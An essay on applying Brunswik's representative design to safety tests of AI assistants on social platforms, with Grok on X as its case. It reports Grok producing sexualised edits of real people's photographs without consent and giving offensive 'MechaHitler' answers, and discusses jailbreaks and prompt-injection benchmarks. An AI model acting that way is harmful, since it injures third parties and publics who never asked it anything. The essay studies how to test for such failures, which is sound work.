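# Representative design for safety tests of AI models deployed on social platforms

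## The model, the assistant built on it and the platform it posts to

Representative design is a method of sampling an experiment's situations from the environment where the experimenter wants to apply the results. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who proposed it, wanted researchers to choose situations as carefully as they choose people.

Suppose a language model passes a company's safety tests, and the company then connects it to a social platform that publishes its replies. Representative design bears on how much anyone could have learned from those tests about whether harm would follow.

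Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X (formerly Twitter), has the fullest public record of any AI assistant deployed on a social platform. Elon Musk founded its developer, xAI, in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and according to Quartz the resulting division runs both Grok and X. The division became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk announced the name SpaceXSI after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Later that month the company used the full name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, in *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). Its earlier documents use the earlier names. The same organisation therefore trains the model, tests it and publishes its replies,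 and is best placed to know what people ask.

### What a safety test examines

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it produces a reply by predicting one piece after another. X describes Grok in these terms on its help page. Programmers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply without going through an app or website.

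People on X use the model only through a system the company builds around it. The company places a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user writes. It also gives the model tools such as web search, adds filters that block some inputs and outputs, and writes code that controls where the reply goes. The model together with all of this is the deployed system. The same model can be part of several deployed systems. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* tested the Grok app, the Grok website and the @grok account on X, and concluded that the account had weaker content rules than the app.

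Developers rely on two main kinds of safety test, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In red-teaming, people or other programs attack the model to provoke bad behaviour, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Either kind is a model-only test when the tester questions the model through an API or a test harness, without the product and platform around it.

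The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is typical. (A model card is a developer's published report of a model's test results.) xAI wrote a set of requests that violate its safety policy, sent each one to Grok as a single message with no conversation before it, and had a second model grade whether Grok had helped or refused. Grok answered 5% or 7% of the requests, depending on the version.

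The developer decides what counts as passing. For example, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two thresholds for release. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

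Results also vary greatly with the kind of situation tested. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the violation rate on harmful chat requests was 0.00, and it stayed at or below 0.02 when the testers added jailbreaks. The rate was 0.30 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks carried out with tools, and 0.33 on AgentDojo, so anyone who looked only at the chat figures would have formed a very different idea of the model. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), AgentDojo tests whether malicious tools and users can divert the model from its assigned task to another one, such as sending out private data. An assistant that reads public threads constantly takes in text from strangers, so in that respect AgentDojo is closer to its working conditions than a list of harmful chat requests is. The resemblance is loose, since the benchmark has no threads, onlookers or photographs of real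 people.

Some tests come closer to the product, as when xAI reported Grok 4's refusal results for both the API and the web version. A model can also be tested before its public deployment. When SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) was published in August, programmers could already use the model through the API and in coding and office software, but its addition to X was planned for "a later date". The company had tested the final version of the model, except where noted, but the results could not describe its behaviour as @grok because it was not yet running as @grok. Less than six weeks later, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced a successor with a new and larger base model, so the measurements had to be repeated.

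### One request to @grok

Suppose an X user posts a photograph of a flooded street and says it shows a particular town that morning. A second user doubts it and replies, "@grok is this true?" These were the most common words people sent the bot in its first six months on X, according to a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that Indicator covered.

Users make a request by tagging the assistant, usually partway through a conversation. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests from the spring of 2025 and found that 79.8% were replies inside existing threads. The words of a request mean little without the thread. "This" may refer to the photograph, to the claim about the town, or to something a third user wrote further up. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that some users typed only "@grok".

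The system around the model has to supply the context that the request's wording leaves out, so it combines the request with the thread, any images and the account's system prompt. According to X, Grok can also decide to search public posts and the web, and the results are added to the input. This input and the people involved make up the situation, meaning everything the assistant faces when it must reply, so two requests with identical wording can be entirely different situations.

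Outsiders see only part of that input. SpaceXAI uses the code-sharing site GitHub to publish prompts for the @grok bot. In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison searched the history of these prompts for a line that the company had blamed for a recent failure, but did not find it. A researcher who copies the public prompt into a test may therefore not be testing what runs on X.

Next the model writes a reply, which appears in the thread under the name @grok unless filters stop it. Bobek and colleagues found a median wait of 2.68 minutes in their data. Many requests never get an answer. Mei and colleagues tracked the account from August to November 2025 and found replies to about 62% of the posts that mentioned it. Unpaid users had tighter usage limits, which may explain some of the missing replies. Even so, the account posted about 13,000 replies an hour on average, far too many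 for a person to read each one before it went out.

From then on the reply is a post like any other. The user who asked, the user who posted the photograph and anyone else who opens the thread can read it, answer it, dispute it, or copy it into another argument. Mei and colleagues checked a sample of Grok's replies again after 48 hours and found that 43% had received at least one reply.

X also lets users ask the same assistant privately. A user can press a button on the post about the flood and get an explanation in a chat window. The question and even the answer might be the same as in a public exchange, but neither appears in the thread.

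### From a situation to harm

The request about the flood passes along a chain that runs from situation to response, then to publication, exposure and harm. Over any period, the total can be written as a product:

**expected harm = number of situations × misbehaviour rate × share published × harm per published failure**

The misbehaviour rate is the share of replies that a fixed grading procedure marks as a given kind of failure. The share published is the fraction of those failures that get past the filters and limits and appear on the platform. The last factor includes exposure, meaning how many people and which people a published reply reaches, because the harm from a false accusation depends on who reads it. The formula holds by arithmetic if each factor is an average over the cases that remain after the previous factors, but the numbers are hard to get.

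A model-only test measures only the misbehaviour rate, and only for the prompts in the test. The other three factors depend on the platform and its users. The misbehaviour rate also depends partly on them, because it is an average over the situations that arise. For example, an assistant might fail on 0.1% of ordinary questions and on 20% of requests to alter a stranger's photograph (both figures are invented). If photograph requests make up 1% of traffic, the overall rate is about 0.3%. If a craze raises that share to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 2.1%, seven times as high, even though the model has not changed.

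The target population of situations is the full set of situations to which a tester wants to apply a result, together with how often each occurs. A refusal benchmark is a poor sample of this population and can make failures look either more or less common than they are. Every prompt in such a benchmark is a harmful request, whereas most people on X want to know about a film or a news story, so compliance with harmful requests may be much rarer in live use than on the benchmark. Live use also includes failures that the benchmark doesn't test for, such as a confident wrong answer about the flooded street.

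Even a low failure rate can produce many failures on a platform with a high volume of replies. At 13,000 replies an hour, one failure in every 10,000 published replies comes to about 31 published failures a day. A table that rounds to two decimals shows 0.00 for any rate below 0.005, and a rate just under that limit would produce more than 1,500 failures a day. Mistaking 0.00 for "never" therefore matters little in a test of a few hundred prompts but a great deal on a platform. The 0.00 for Grok 4.20 can't be directly converted into a daily count for X, however, because it comes from a different mix of requests.

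xAI has argued that public deployment is itself a kind of evaluation. In its framework the company cited Grok's availability on X as an example of evaluation in real-world conditions, and said that it watches public interactions and responds quickly to risks as they appear. There is something to this. Most people use AI in private, where outsiders cannot see failures and so cannot report them, while anybody can flag a bad post by @grok. The situations are also real ones, in their real proportions. But a company that learns of a failure this way learns of it after publication, when the harm may already have happened. Monitoring can limit the number of later failures. It does nothing for a decision about whether to connect the model in the first place.

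### What a private chat lacks

Moving from private chat to public deployment changes several factors of the product at once. Public deployment involves third parties who did not ask the assistant for anything, it has an audience, and the assistant's replies become part of the situations it later responds to.

The man who posted the flood photograph did not ask Grok to judge him. Other third parties have had much stronger reason to object. Common Sense Media describes users who tagged @grok under photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, and had it produce sexualised versions without their consent. On X the system itself posts the result, often in the thread where the person posted, whereas in a private chat about an absent person the user would have to pass it on. A grader who sees only the request and the reply will struggle to score this kind of harm, because neither shows whether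 the person in the picture agreed.

An audience affects what people ask. Mei and colleagues saw users call on Grok to settle arguments and to back their side in front of others, uses that make less sense when nobody is watching. The typical reply reaches very few people. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues checked had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304. The mean for Grok's replies was 147 views, so a small number had far more views than the rest. Common Sense Media warns that harmful content from the account can reach millions of people instantly, but that would be far from typical. Most of the harm from a false rumour probably comes from the few widely seen replies, though 20 views of an altered photograph may be enough to cause harm if the viewers are the victim's classmates.

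Grok's replies can also become part of its later input. Almost half of the interactions that Mei and colleagues sampled took place deep in a thread, sometimes below earlier answers from Grok, and some users quoted an old answer instead of asking for a new one. Search can return material about earlier replies too. In a July 2025 statement that Willison quoted, xAI explained why Grok 4 had been giving an offensive answer when people asked for its surname. Having no surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about an earlier episode in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". A test could have produced that error only if the model had search and the meme already existed. Replies affect later models most slowly through training, since X may share people's exchanges with Grok, and the results they received, for that use.

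## Brunswik's case for sampling situations

Anyone who writes test prompts for a model is choosing situations to test it in, usually without a method. Experimental psychologists once had much the same habit. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) pointed out that they chose their subjects with great care but took very little care in choosing what to show them.

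Brunswik took his examples from research on whether people can judge character or intelligence from appearance. One researcher had 323 judges watch films of 15 students. Another cited a newspaper story in which a crowd failed to tell a railway president from a criminal seated on the same stage. He offered the story as proof that such judgements are generally futile. A crowd ten times as large would not have made that conclusion safer, because only two people were being judged.

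Brunswik called this a double standard. His student Kenneth Hammond, who promoted the idea for decades, summed up the remedy in *Representative Design* (1998) by writing that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Brunswik suspected that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, since people are probably more alike than situations are.

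### Tied and untied variables

Brunswik criticized systematic design, the usual experimental method, in which the experimenter changes one condition, holds the others fixed and sees whether the response changes. In the factorial version, the experimenter changes several conditions and tests every combination. The method is good at establishing causes, but it interferes with the correlations between conditions. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities vary together. At 1 they rise and fall together in a perfect linear relationship, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. In ordinary life most conditions are partly correlated, but an experimenter who sets them by hand tends to push the correlation to 1 or 0.

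The Galton bar is a device for testing how finely people can compare lengths. An observer looks at two lines at the same distance and judges which is longer. Because the distance is the same, the longer line also casts the longer image on the retina, so physical length and retinal length have a correlation of 1. Experimenters therefore can't tell which of the two the observer is responding to, however many trials they run. Outside the laboratory, the smaller object often casts the larger image, as when a cup is nearby and a lorry is far away. An observer who relied only on retinal length could do very well on the bar but judge sizes very badly in everyday life.

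Brunswik illustrated the opposite fault, untying, with an experiment of his own. Judges looked at photographs of 46 student soldiers and estimated their intelligence and personality. The soldiers all wore the same clothes and held the same posture, so neither could influence the judges. Clothes and posture are very likely related to personality to some extent, and strangers may rely on them. By removing that link, the experiment measured how well people judge without some of the information they normally have. A factorial design removes all such links among its variables. Brunswik's example was a study of rats pulling strings, in which the experimenters set five variables at three levels each and gave each of the 243 combinations to one rat. This made all the correlations among the five variables zero, whatever they might be in the places where rats normally live.

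Tests of language models can have both faults. If every prompt about weapons in a refusal benchmark comes from an imaginary attacker, the topic and the intention are tied. A model that refuses whenever weapons come up will get the same score as a model that recognises bad intentions. The two models would behave very differently on a social platform, where many people ask about weapons because of a shooting in the news. A test that sends each request as a single message has the other fault, because it cuts the link between a request and the thread above it.

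Brunswik gave an example in which this kind of mistake had practical consequences. During the Second World War, recruits took a depth-perception test as part of their medical examination. They lined up rods at equal distances in a setting that offered almost no cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' views. Scores on the test had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth when landing an aeroplane. Brunswik thought nobody should have expected one, because the test and the landing had almost no cues in common.

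Brunswik didn't want psychologists to give up systematic experiments. Such experiments can prove that something happens under at least some conditions, which is often all a researcher needs. They are least useful for measuring how much each of several competing factors contributes in ordinary surroundings. Similarly, one successful jailbreak in red-teaming proves that a model can fail, and a developer may want to fix the fault on that evidence alone, but it doesn't show how often users will run into the failure.

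### The student who judged whatever she was looking at

In representative design, Brunswik's alternative, the researcher leaves the correlations in the sampled situations as they are. In 1944, Brunswik published a study to show that this was feasible. It examined size constancy, the ability to see an object's actual size even though its image on the retina shrinks with distance.

Over four weeks, a recorder followed a student at Berkeley through her normal routine and stopped her at random intervals, indoors and outdoors. Each time, she picked the length most conspicuous to her and estimated it. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* (2006), describe one exchange in which she chose a second-floor window and estimated it at three and a half feet. She also estimated how far away the object was and how large it looked as a flat projection, as in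 a painting. The recorder made separate estimates from the same spot and then measured everything.

They collected 174 situations this way. Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the length lay at right angles to the student's line of sight, because slanted objects raise the separate problem of distorted shape. Her estimates of physical size correlated 0.99 with the measured sizes. She was much worse at estimating projected size, the size of the image on her retina. Those correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 across analyses, and some estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

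Even a large error barely lowers the 0.99 correlation, because the longest object in the sample was about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Brunswik acknowledged that a few of the participant's estimates were wrong by a factor of three or four.

Laboratory experiments had already established that size constancy exists. Sampling situations showed how well it works across a month of one person's life, and in what surroundings. Physical size and retinal size had a correlation of 0.70 across the 93 situations. Among the 59 objects longer than 10 centimetres, the correlation was 0.14, so image size was a very poor guide to physical size. In the Galton bar experiment, the experimenter fixes this correlation at 1.

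Brunswik also used the sample to check some textbook findings. People in laboratories tend to underestimate distant objects slightly, and the student did too. Weber's law, under which errors of judgement grow in proportion to the size of the thing judged, also held. But she did not show the vertical illusion, in which people consistently judge a vertical line in a laboratory drawing to be longer than a horizontal line of equal length. Her judgements tended slightly the other way, though she had judged only 25 vertical lengths and 57 horizontal ones, too few to prove that the illusion is absent from daily life. The laboratory result had come from a handful of patterns, such as an upside-down T, and testing more people on those patterns could not have revealed how far the illusion extended beyond them.

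The study had obvious weaknesses. It had one subject, although the recorder's estimates were about as accurate as hers. Brunswik admitted that it took an enormous amount of time. According to Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage's *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (2004), he also conceded that he had never precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling from. And 93 situations are very few for studying rare events, since something that happens in one situation out of a thousand would most likely not have come up.

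### Cues and the lens model

The student had no direct access to the size of the window, so she had to infer it from cues. A cue is anything an observer can detect that tends to go with the thing the observer wants to know. No cue is perfect. Brunswik measured the worth of a cue by its correlation with the thing it indicates, and called this correlation the cue's ecological validity. (Later writers used the phrase for how well a result holds in real settings, which Hammond regarded as a corruption of it.)

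A doctoral student, Stanford Seidner, made early measurements of this kind from photographs in a popular magazine. The higher an object appeared in the picture, the further away it tended to be, with a validity of about 0.6. The number of things visible between two objects had a validity of about 0.4 as a cue to the distance between them, and brightness had a validity of about 0.2. Seidner used only 12 pictures for each cue, and Brunswik expected the numbers to change considerably.

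Brunswik pictured the whole process as a lens. Cues spread out like rays of light from the thing being judged, and the observer brings them together in a single judgement. Ecological validity describes the link between a cue and the thing. Utilisation is the correlation between a cue and the judgement, so it measures how heavily the observer relies on that cue. Achievement is the correlation between the judgement and the thing, so it measures how well the observer judges.

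A small invented example connects the three. Suppose that 100 posts on a platform each contain a photograph and a claim about it, and that 50 of the claims are false. Of the false posts, 40 name no source, and neither do 10 of the true ones. With even splits like these, the correlation is simply the difference between two proportions. Since 80% of false posts and 20% of true posts lack a source, the cue's ecological validity is 0.6. A reader calls 45 of the 50 unsourced posts false, and 5 of the 50 sourced ones, which makes her utilisation 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If she relies on nothing else, her achievement is the product:

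**0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48**

She gets 74 of the 100 posts right. Now suppose a tester builds the set of posts instead of collecting it, and the reader keeps judging the same way.

| How the 100 posts came about | Ecological validity of the cue | Reader's achievement | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester ties the variables: all false posts lack a source and all true posts have one | 1.0 | 0.80 | 90 |
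| Posts collected from the platform | 0.6 | 0.48 | 74 |
| Tester unties the variables: half of each group lacks a source | 0.0 | 0.00 | 50 |

The reader's score therefore ranges from nearly perfect to no better than a coin toss, depending entirely on a choice the tester made about the posts.

In life, people rarely rely on a single cue. When one is missing or unreliable, they switch to another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. Dhami and colleagues give the example of a bail hearing, where the judge has to predict whether a defendant will abscond. If the file contains nothing about the defendant's ties to the community, the judge may use age instead. Brunswik thought this switching was central to how people cope with an uncertain world. An experiment that fixes or removes most of the cues prevents this switching, so it may alter the process the researcher hoped to study.

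Researchers can also use the lens model to find the cause of a poor performance. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a 1954 study in which ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from a Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between estimate and IQ was 0.47, and a statistical formula that combined the four most valid cues reached only 0.48. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, their median rose to 0.64. Some clinicians did use worthless cues or ignore good ones, but much of the limit came from the information they had. An assistant that gives a wrong answer about a photograph of a flooded street may be limited in the same way, so the grader needs to know whether the thread contained anything that could have settled the question.

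### Overconfidence with selected and sampled questions

Brunswik argued for sampling situations but had no experiment comparing it with the usual method. Researchers studying overconfidence later ran one. In a typical overconfidence study, people answer general-knowledge questions, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and say how confident they are in each answer. They are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% sure, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%. Many psychologists took this as evidence of a basic flaw in human reasoning.

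Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed instead that people can look overconfident because of how experimenters choose questions. Someone asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore is larger may not know the populations, but may remember that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports and infer that it is the larger city. Among the 50 largest American cities, this kind of inference is right about 60% of the time when it can be made. A person who has learned this from experience will report 60% confidence and, over a random set of city pairs, will be right 60% of the time. But Baltimore was larger, and pairs with surprising answers like this make good quiz questions. If the experimenter picks too many of them, the same person will look overconfident.

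The experiments supported this. When the questions came from a random sample of German cities, people answered 71.7% correctly, with an average confidence of 70.8%. On a selected set of questions, they answered 52.9% correctly with an average confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. Accuracy was almost 19 points lower on the selected set, but confidence was only about 4 points lower. People had apparently tuned their confidence to ordinary questions and could not know that someone had picked these to be difficult.

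Critics replied that the selected questions were harder, and that people are overconfident on hard questions however the experimenter chooses them. Peter Juslin and two colleagues tested this in 2000 by pooling 130 sets of data. Hoffrage and Hertwig report that average overconfidence was 9% in the 95 sets with selected questions and 1% in the 35 sets with representative ones, each with a margin of about 2 points. Differences in difficulty could not explain the gap. Representative sampling also reduced hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an answer, that one would have known it. In one experiment, 42% of selected questions produced the bias, compared with 29% of representative ones.

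The overconfidence result has survived reanalysis fairly well, but random sampling alone does not always eliminate overconfidence. Hoffrage asked Austrian students to compare American cities. Ten students who received random pairs from all cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants got 72.3% right and were 70.7% confident on average. Another ten received random pairs from cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants. Their accuracy was 61.5% and their confidence 73.6%, an overconfidence of 12.1 points. A plausible reason is that the students had heard of more of the big cities, which made them more confident, although having heard of a city was now a weaker sign that it was the larger of the pair.

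Both groups had random samples, so the difference came from the population that Hoffrage sampled. Someone testing an assistant on X makes a similar choice when deciding whether to sample from all requests or only those about breaking news. People disagree about which population is right.

Outside this line of work the evidence is more mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh cues in representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them found differences. In one of the six, 18 judges in San Diego set bail for invented defendants, whose cases combined four facts in every possible way. Three of the facts had a significant influence on the amount. The researchers then observed five of the same judges in court, over 105 real cases, and found that only one fact had a significant influence. The test with invented cases had given a misleading picture of how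 experienced professionals behave at work. Some of the difference may be statistical, though, because facts in real cases tend to be correlated, which makes the separate influence of each harder to detect.

### Real situations and constructed ones

Collecting data by interrupting a student for a month is laborious, so Hammond distinguished two ways to make a test representative. Substantive sampling takes real situations from the environment, as Brunswik did. Formal sampling lets the researcher construct situations in the laboratory, provided the situations keep the environment's statistical structure. That structure includes the number of cues, their values and how often each value occurs, how the cues correlate with each other, and how well each cue predicts the outcome.

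In Hammond's main example, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 roads. The researchers described each road by ten features, such as lane width, taking eight from highway department records and measuring the other two from videotapes. They also knew each road's accident rate over seven years, so they could check the engineers' answers. Depending on the condition, an engineer saw film, bar graphs or formulas. Even in the bar graphs, the features varied and correlated as they do on real roads. Dhami and Mumpower quote Hammond's view that representing the "real world" is a meaningless demand, and that the statistical properties of the task have to match instead. A test can therefore look artificial and still be representative. Usernames and a convincing layout don't make a test representative if its mixture of cases hardly ever occurs.

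Even researchers in Brunswik's tradition often neglect the structure. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 of their studies and found that 42 used hypothetical cases constructed by the researchers. Of those 42, 33 used factorial combinations, which make the statistics easier by setting the correlations between cues to zero. Only three used representative combinations, which take time to construct because the researcher has to study the environment before writing any cases.

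The same holds for anyone who writes artificial threads to test an assistant. Their threads can only be as representative as their knowledge of the platform allows, so they would need to know how often requests come with an image, how often the thread is already hostile, and how often both occur together. A sound sample of real threads already has those proportions, along with features that nobody has thought to measure.

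### From a student to a model on a platform

In Brunswik's terms, the deployed system takes the place of the student. Her month at Berkeley corresponds to the platform's traffic, and the window she happened to be looking at corresponds to a request with its thread, images and search results. A grading procedure replaces the recorder's tape measure but is much less reliable, because people agree more easily on the height of a window than on whether a joke is harassment.

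Brunswik's method suits a model better than it suits people in one respect. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, describes it as a quarter turn of the usual data table, with many situations and few people, or even only one. Studying a single person is a concern in psychology because the next person may be different. On X, the same deployed system answers everyone who tags @grok, so a tester who has sampled that system's situations well doesn't need to sample other subjects.

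The mapping is looser for repetition. The student could judge each window only once, because the second time she would have remembered her answer. A tester can give a model the same input a hundred times without it remembering earlier runs, as long as tools such as web search return the same results. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the replies will differ. This lets the tester distinguish a thread on which the system always fails from one on which it fails one time in a hundred, which a single run can't do. The tester can also take a real thread, remove only the photograph and run it again, which combines a systematic experiment with a sampled situation. Brunswik expected such hybrids to become more common. Repetition does not add situations, however. A thousand replies to ten prompts still cover only ten situations, and counting them as a thousand would repeat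 the mistake made with the 323 judges and the 15 students.

Brunswik could also assume that the student was much the same person in the fourth week as in the first. But a company can replace its model or rewrite the system prompt overnight, and the old results then describe a system that no longer exists. The sampled situations stay useful longer because the tester can run the new system on them, but they also go out of date as the news changes and people adjust their requests to what the assistant will do.

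His theory also assumed that people have adapted to the surroundings they live in. The student had spent her life among windows and buildings. A language model learns most of its behavior from material other than the platform's, and its training may never have included the cues that matter in a public thread. A model's good performance elsewhere is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform on the platform than an experienced person's would be.

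Finally, Brunswik wanted to know how well people usually do. A correlation is a reasonable measure of that but a bad measure of safety. The student's correlation of 0.99 was compatible with a few estimates being wrong by a factor of three or four, and a similar average could hide the few replies that do most of the harm. Safety testers can choose situations the way Brunswik did, but they should count the failures and count the serious ones separately.

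## Disputes over which situations to sample and when realism matters

Brunswik told researchers to sample situations from the population they want to draw conclusions about. He gave much less guidance on how to choose that population, and some psychologists replied that a good experiment may not need one. Anyone testing an assistant before it posts in public has to decide whether to define a population of situations and, if so, which one. A thousand requests from last month and a thousand jailbreaks could both be used to test the same model, but they would give very different failure rates.

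### Which population to sample

Hoffrage and Hertwig call the population being sampled a reference class and asked how wide it should be. The width determined whether Hoffrage's Austrian students looked overconfident about American cities, partly because a cue that predicts well in a wide class can predict poorly in a narrow one.

Hoffrage and Hertwig show this with six imaginary objects, A to F, in descending order of size. Only A and C have a certain feature, and a person guesses that an object with the feature is larger than one without it. Eight pairs contain one object of each kind, and the guess is right for seven of them. If the class shrinks to A, B and C, only two such pairs remain. The guess is right for A and B but wrong for B and C, so its success rate falls from 87.5% to 50%, although the three remaining objects have not changed.

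Real cities show a similar pattern. When two German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants were compared, the one with an intercity railway stop was the larger 77% of the time. When the comparison was limited to the 16 cities with more than 300,000, the one with a stop was the smaller every time.

Hoffrage and Hertwig doubt that logic can settle which class of situations to sample, because a sample that represents one class will misrepresent a wider or narrower one. They compare the problem to life insurance, where an insurer can group the same customer by age, job, income or eating habits, and each grouping may give a different risk of death. As far as they know, neither insurers nor probability theorists have found the correct grouping.

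They have a partial answer for studies of confidence. People's confidence should match their accuracy only if the questions come from the class in which they learned their cues. This is a good argument for sampling from the environment in which the subject learned, at least when the experimenter wants to judge whether the subject reasons well. For a language model, that environment would be its training material, and a developer could use such a sample to check whether training had worked. But it would make a poor safety test, because a false accusation on X does the same damage whether or not training prepared the model for the thread, and testing ought to reveal gaps between training and the platform.

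Hoffrage and Hertwig discuss how to set the boundaries of a class of situations, but a tester also has to choose which period to sample from. One advantage of today's traffic is that people can count it. Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest using such counts to set the boundaries, since people come across Frankfurt far more often than Zeulenroda. They also suggest sampling situations from the subject's daily life, as Brunswik did with the student at Berkeley. In *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, Hogarth (2005) describes a modern version in which he contacted 34 students and business executives on their mobile phones, up to four times a day for up to two weeks, and collected about 1,200 of their decisions. Drawing requests at random from a platform's log follows the same principle with much less effort.

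However, a decision to release a system concerns traffic that does not exist yet. If a company adds a button for editing any photograph in a thread, its old log contains no requests made with that button. No method of sampling the log can show how common such requests will be, so the tester has to construct the situations and assume a frequency.

The tester can at least work out how much depends on the assumption. Take the invented assistant that fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of requests to alter a stranger's photograph. Its overall misbehaviour rate is

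**0.1% + 19.9% × share of photograph requests**

If the company will accept a rate of 1%, photograph requests push the rate over that limit once they exceed about 4.5% of traffic. Perhaps nobody knows beforehand whether their share will be 2% or 10%. The company can give the button to a small group of users and count the requests, though early users may not behave like later ones. It should also report the results for the new requests separately, because a single average would hide the fact that part of it rests on a guess.

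### Whether a test has to resemble life

Hammond reported two main objections to representative design from experimental psychologists. The first was that researchers can't sample situations, or at least not easily. Hammond thought technology was already overcoming this problem, since researchers could, for example, replay recorded radar images to weather forecasters. The second was that psychologists did not want to generalise beyond their experiments, only to learn what happens under the conditions that test their hypotheses. Hammond found this objection harder to answer and thought the two sides had reached an impasse.

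The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment. Mook argued that critics often fault an experiment for failing to generalise when its author never meant it to. A researcher may only want to know whether something can happen, even if it rarely does. Or a theory may predict what should happen in a laboratory, and so should be tested there. Artificial conditions can even strengthen a result, since an effect that appears under conditions that make it unlikely must be fairly robust.

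Some strange experiments have produced findings that held up well. In 1968, two psychologists had people study words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights. People recalled the words best when the conditions for study and recall matched. Nobody learns that way in ordinary life, but divers later showed the same pattern with words they had studied under water or on land.

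Brunswik once used the kind of experiment that Mook defended. In the 1930s, psychologists running maze experiments usually rewarded a rat every time it went one way and never when it went the other. Brunswik thought nature was seldom so reliable, and in a 1939 study he made the reward uncertain. According to Hammond, Brunswik found a threshold at which uncertainty began to affect learning. The uncertain reward may have made the maze more like a rat's surroundings, but this was still a laboratory experiment showing how uncertainty can affect learning.

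Hogarth considered the same question in economics, though he did not discuss Mook. Researchers in economics often describe experimental tasks in abstract terms because the theory is abstract. Hogarth accepted that an abstract task can represent an abstract theory, but he found the reasoning circular because an economic theory is useful only if it predicts behaviour in the economy. He suggested that someone who wants to apply the theory to the market for pig iron might as well give people tasks about pig iron.

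His best evidence is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose A and 4, or only A. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. The puzzle becomes easy when it concerns a bar where people drinking alcohol must be over 21. People readily see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. A researcher who had used only the cards would have badly underestimated people's ability to check a rule in a bar.

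Hogarth's argument counts against anyone who assumes, without checking, that an artificial result holds in ordinary life. It is weaker against Mook, who was defending researchers who make no such claim, and Hogarth himself called abstract experiments interesting as a first step. The comparison between the cards and the bar is also a controlled experiment. The researchers learned that context matters by changing the story while keeping the logic fixed.

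Stress tests of AI models rest on reasoning like Mook's. A stress test deliberately uses extreme conditions to find out where something breaks. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in a million replies and sends 13,000 replies an hour, the mistake would appear on the platform about every three days. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have only a 1% chance of including it. Testers who deliberately try to provoke the mistake might find it in an afternoon, and it would be just as dangerous even if the prompt that produced it was unrealistic.

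Even so, a stress test needs some realism. To show that a failure can happen on X, testers have to use conditions that could arise on X. A jailbreak that requires rewriting the system prompt proves little about @grok if users can't do that. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because users may try something the testers did not.

Mook's point about the added force of artificial conditions is harder to apply to models. A model that withstands elaborate jailbreaks may still grant a casual request for the same thing, because it may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak. A friendly one-line request under a photograph could then succeed where the jailbreak failed, so the tester would have to try both.

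### Sampling situations or mapping them

A tester with time for only a few thousand runs may not want to use most of them on requests about films and football, as a random sample might require. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes integrative experiment design, in which researchers map the possible situations and then choose which ones to test.

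One criticism of social science experiments is that their results can't be combined. Each study changes one or two conditions and fixes the rest, often without recording why. For example, researchers have studied for a century whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone, with mixed results. Because the studies differ in so many undocumented ways, nobody can tell whether two of them contradict each other or tested different things.

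Integrative design begins with a list of every feature that might matter. For group performance, Almaatouq and colleagues expect more than 50, including the type of task and the mix of skills in the group. Each feature is a dimension of the map, and each possible experiment is a point on it. If each feature can only be present or absent, D features give 2^D possible experiments. Eight features give 256, 20 give over a million and 30 give over a billion, so researchers can run only a tiny fraction of them when there are many features.

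They therefore start with a small random set and fit a statistical model that predicts the result at every point, including untested ones. A procedure called active learning uses those predictions to pick the experiments likely to be most informative. They run these, update the model and repeat. They judge the model by how well it predicts the results of experiments that weren't used to fit it.

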